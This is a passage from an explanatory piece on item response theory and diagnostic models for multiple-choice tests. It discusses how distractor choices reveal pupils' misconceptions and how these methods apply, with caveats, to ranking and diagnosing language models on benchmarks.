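exp(*a*ₖ*θ* + *c*ₖ) ÷ the sum of exp(*a*ₕ*θ* + *c*ₕ) over all the options *h*.

Each option has a slope *a*ₖ, which sets how its appeal changes with ability, and a constant *c*ₖ, which sets its appeal to a person of average ability. In an invented item with three options, the key has *a* = 1 and *c* = 0, the misconception has *a* = 0 and *c* = 1, and a filler has *a* = −1 and *c* = 0.

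| Ability | Key | Misconception | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| 0 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% | 1% |

A person who picks the filler and a person who picks the misconception both score zero on accuracy. The person who picks the filler is far more likely to have an ability of −2 than of 2. The person who picks the misconception is most likely to have an ability near the middle, and is equally likely to be at −2 or 2.

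Bock tried the method on 20 vocabulary items. Scoring every option measured ability substantially more precisely for people below the median and about as precisely for those above it. This makes sense, since strong test-takers give few wrong answers to learn from.

Bock's formula allows a distractor to rise and then fall in popularity, but it can't reproduce the dip Sadler found in the key's share. When the key has the largest slope, its share can only grow with ability. Sadler therefore used an extended version with a hidden category for people who don't know the answer and guess. If 90 of 100 weak pupils have no idea and a third of them guess the key, it gets 30 choices from guessing alone. As pupils learn more, fewer of them guess and more settle on the misconception, so the key can lose lucky guesses before enough pupils understand the material to make up for them.

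### Estimating who holds a misconception

The nominal response model still places everyone on a single scale of ability. Diagnostic classification models instead estimate which of several skills or misconceptions a person has. Many start from a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each item, a column for each skill, and a 1 wherever the item requires the skill. In DINA, one of the simplest, a person who has every skill an item requires answers correctly except for an occasional slip, and anyone else answers correctly only by guessing.

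Versions for multiple choice can link the distractors to misconceptions. The calculation can be illustrated with 2/5. Suppose that 30% of pupils add numerators and denominators, that these pupils choose such an option 80% of the time, and that other pupils choose it 10% of the time. After one such choice, the probability that a pupil holds the misconception is

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 77%.

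If the pupil chooses the misconception option again on a second sum, the probability that they hold the misconception rises to 96%. If they avoid it, the probability falls to 43%. A single answer is therefore evidence of a misconception, but rarely enough to establish one.

Bradshaw and Templin (2013), in *Combining Item Response Theory and Diagnostic Classification Models*, estimate each student's overall ability together with a separate probability for each misconception, so that one test can both rank students and guide their teachers. In simulations of large-scale tests, the estimates were reasonably accurate. Ma et al. (2024) object that this method and two similar ones are complex. Such methods also need many test-takers. By Sadler's rule of thumb, the 47 astronomy items needed at least 799 test-takers, because each answer option has its own parameters to estimate.

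### What a language model's wrong choice shows

These calculations assume that people who choose 2/5 mostly do so by adding the numerators and the denominators. A misconception label explains a language model's choice only if the model made that same mistake. The model might instead choose 2/5 because it tends to choose the first option, or because the wording resembles something in its training data. It might also rule out 1/5 as too small and 7/8 as too large, then guess wrongly between the remaining two.

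The diagnosis becomes much weaker if test-takers often choose the option for other reasons. If test-takers without the misconception chose 2/5 in 40% of cases instead of 10%, choosing it once would raise the probability of the misconception from 30% to only 46%.

In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models 2,399 questions, then changed the letters in front of the options while keeping the options' wording and order. This change alone led the models to choose a different option in 43% of 43,182 cases. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may change their answers less often.

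Luo and colleagues also studied leaderboard records of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. One task asks whether a person in a chain of truth-tellers and liars is telling the truth. A model called BgGPT got all 122 items right whose answer is "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer is "No", while Hebrew-Gemma got all the "No" items right and none of the "Yes" items. The records don't include the models' answers, but a model that always gave the same answer would produce this pattern. Each model scored about 50%, which a reader could take as a partial grasp of the logic. A tag such as "loses track of who is lying" would lead the developer to try to fix the wrong problem.

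Another problem with labels based on pupils' errors is that the numbers estimated for pupils may not apply to models. Liu and colleagues found that when language models err, they choose students' favourite distractor more often than chance, but the relationship is moderate. In their study, the probabilities that models gave to the lettered distractors had a correlation of only 0.28 to 0.37 with the shares of students choosing them. When the models rated each option's text separately, the correlation was at most 0.18 among models of 7 billion parameters or more. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) reaches a more negative conclusion, that models spread their choices in ways very similar to one another but with very little resemblance to people. A slope or misconception rate estimated from pupils therefore needs to be estimated again on language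 models before anyone uses it to diagnose a model.

Asking the model to explain its choice is a weak check. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) reviews evidence that models' explanations often don't reflect how they reached their answers, and that people still find these explanations convincing. Models also struggle to say why a distractor is wrong.

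Behaviour on new items is better evidence. An examiner can write four multiple-choice fraction sums and put the answer that comes from adding the numerators and adding the denominators in a different position each time. A model that always picks the first option will choose that answer once, while a model that follows the faulty rule will choose it all four times. Having the model answer without any options, as in the clean experiment described earlier, prevents it from relying on option position or elimination.

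### Item response theory on AI benchmarks

Balepur and colleagues recommend item response theory mainly for choosing items. Builders often measure an item's difficulty by the share of models that solve it, without considering which models those are. Suppose only one of ten models solves an item. The item is probably hard and useful if that model is the best of the ten, but the key is probably wrong if it is the worst. The success rate is 10% either way, but discrimination is positive in the first case and negative in the second, so a builder can keep items with high positive discrimination.

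Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this reasoning into a detector of miskeyed items. They used the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items and a formula with two more parameters:

probability of matching the key = *c* + (*d* − *c*) ÷ {1 + exp[−*a*(*θ* − *b*)]}.

The floor *c* is the chance of success for a very weak model, and the ceiling *d* is the chance for a very strong one. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each item twice, with the ceiling fixed at 1 and then at 0. An item is suspect if the zero ceiling fits better, because this means stronger models choose the marked answer less often than weaker ones.

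Of the 200 most suspect items, 95% were miskeyed, not counting those with no clear best answer. When Land and Bikel ranked items by low discrimination in the two-parameter formula, the figure was 72.5%. For both figures, GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong by combining the judgements of several strong models, so an error that all strong models share could be counted as a miskeyed item.

In 2021, larger models did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated more myths. A detector of this kind, run on those models, could have flagged sound questions as faulty and removed the ones that revealed the errors the benchmark was built to find. Benchmark builders who want to diagnose why models fail should have a person read the flagged questions before deleting any.

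A model's agreement with wrong answer keys can help explain its behaviour. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with the detected wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Its answers don't show which happened.

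Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, applied Bock's idea to language models. They used 189 models and 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks, and recorded the probability that each model gave to every option. They then compared the resulting ability estimates with Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between models' answers to open-ended prompts. For the 48 models on both lists, the rank correlations were:

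| Measure of ability | Correlation with Arena |
|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 0.866 |
| Two-parameter logistic model | 0.857 |
| Bock's formula, using the full probabilities | 0.766 |
| Bock's formula, using one choice per item | 0.831 |
| Bock's formula, adapted to language models | 0.920 |

Bock's original formula did worse than counting right answers. Fei and colleagues adapted it to account for each model's preference for certain positions, differences in how thinly models spread their probabilities, and the habits a model falls back on when an item is too hard for it. The adapted version beat raw accuracy, though with 48 models each correlation is uncertain by about 0.02. The result supports the worry about labels, because a wrong choice is more informative about a language model's ability once the analysis has allowed for influences unrelated to the question.

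According to the fitted formula, knowing which distractor a model chose increases the information each item gives about ability by 101%. Information is used here in a technical sense, and doubling it reduces the random error in an ability estimate by about 30%. When Fei and colleagues estimated ability from each model's wrong answers alone, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the ranking based on all answers. Part of this correlation may come from how many errors each model made rather than which ones.

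They also found that 41 well-chosen items could rank models much as all 31,554 did. The rank agreement (Kendall's tau) was 0.85, which means about 92% of pairs of models were in the same order. A company that only wants a ranking could therefore run far fewer items. A developer would learn little from them, though, because they were chosen to measure one general ability and most misconceptions would appear in none of them.

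The study read each model's probabilities at the first word of its answer, without letting it reason first. Current models usually reason before they reply, and many companies don't release these probabilities, so the method would need changes for some of the models that people most want to compare.

### Models with equal scores and different failures

Models with nearly the same score can also differ on many items. In the leaderboard records that Luo and colleagues studied, a small Phi-3 model got 3,253 items right and a much larger DeepSeek model got 3,239, but on 2,158 items, more than a third of the test, only one of the two was right.

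Luo and colleagues analysed such differences by placing every model and item on a map. A model is more likely to succeed on an item when its general ability is higher, the item is easier, or the two are closer on the map. Two models of equal ability can therefore be close to different groups of items. Items whose answer was "Yes" often gathered in one region and items whose answer was "No" in another, so the map partly reflected a tendency to do better with certain answers.

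When Luo and colleagues estimated that tendency and removed it from the scores, the Phi model fell from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. This adjustment is useful for finding out how two models differ, but the evidence doesn't support it as a fairer way to rank them. In their separate trial of label effects, with 17 models, a similar adjustment moved the ranking further from the one obtained by scoring the text of the options, and the correlation between the two fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

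Other papers have tried to replace the single score with a profile of skills. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses DINA to estimate which abilities each model has mastered. *From Scores to Skills* (2025) proposes a similar approach for financial models, with experts filling in the Q-matrix. *SkillEval* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to fill it in, with an average of 2.9 skills listed for each of 9,523 questions. This produced 13,276 different skill descriptions, which a program then grouped.

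These profiles can point a developer to a weak area, such as fractions. They are based on the skills that questions require, not the beliefs behind wrong options, so they can't distinguish a model that adds denominators from one that never finds a common denominator for some other reason. A wrong skill label also causes errors in every model's profile.

### The case for ranking and the case for repair

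The practical case for using a benchmark to rank models is strong. A buyer usually can't repair a model, and a misconception item takes more work to write and check than one whose distractors need only be wrong and tempting. Fei and colleagues' results strengthen this case. They improved a ranking by using wrong answers without knowing why any model gave them, so an option can carry information about ability even if nobody can name the error behind it.

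But a good ranking on multiple choice may not be the ranking a buyer needs. Multiple choice made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, according to Balepur and colleagues, but they estimate that only about 7% of the requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare answers. Most people ask a model to write something. The correlation of 0.866 between accuracy and Arena suggests that this mismatch matters less than it might for a broad ranking, though closely matched models could still rank differently on the two measures.

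Those who want benchmarks to help developers fix models answer that a ranking doesn't show what to fix. Balepur and colleagues illustrate this with two questions about the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants* that GPT-4o got wrong. One was which band a poster in a minor character's house refers to, and the other was how many characters who aren't pets live in SpongeBob's neighbourhood. The model probably got the first wrong because it lacked an obscure fact. The second is easy for anyone who has seen the programme, so a non-expert can look for the step that went wrong. For this reason, Balepur and colleagues would like more questions that are hard for models and easy for people.

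Diagnosing errors from a single item matters less with language models than with pupils, however. A teacher with one lesson and thirty pupils may have no clue other than a well-chosen distractor, whereas a developer can give the same model a thousand new sums overnight. Including 2/5 as a distractor still helps the developer decide which sums to try, and the results can then show whether the model really adds the denominators.

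A benchmark builder can help both groups by publishing which option each model chose on each item and the order in which the options appeared. The leaderboard records that Luo and colleagues used included only whether each answer was right. If such records also included the chosen options, researchers could use them to improve a ranking or look for shared mistakes without running the models again.
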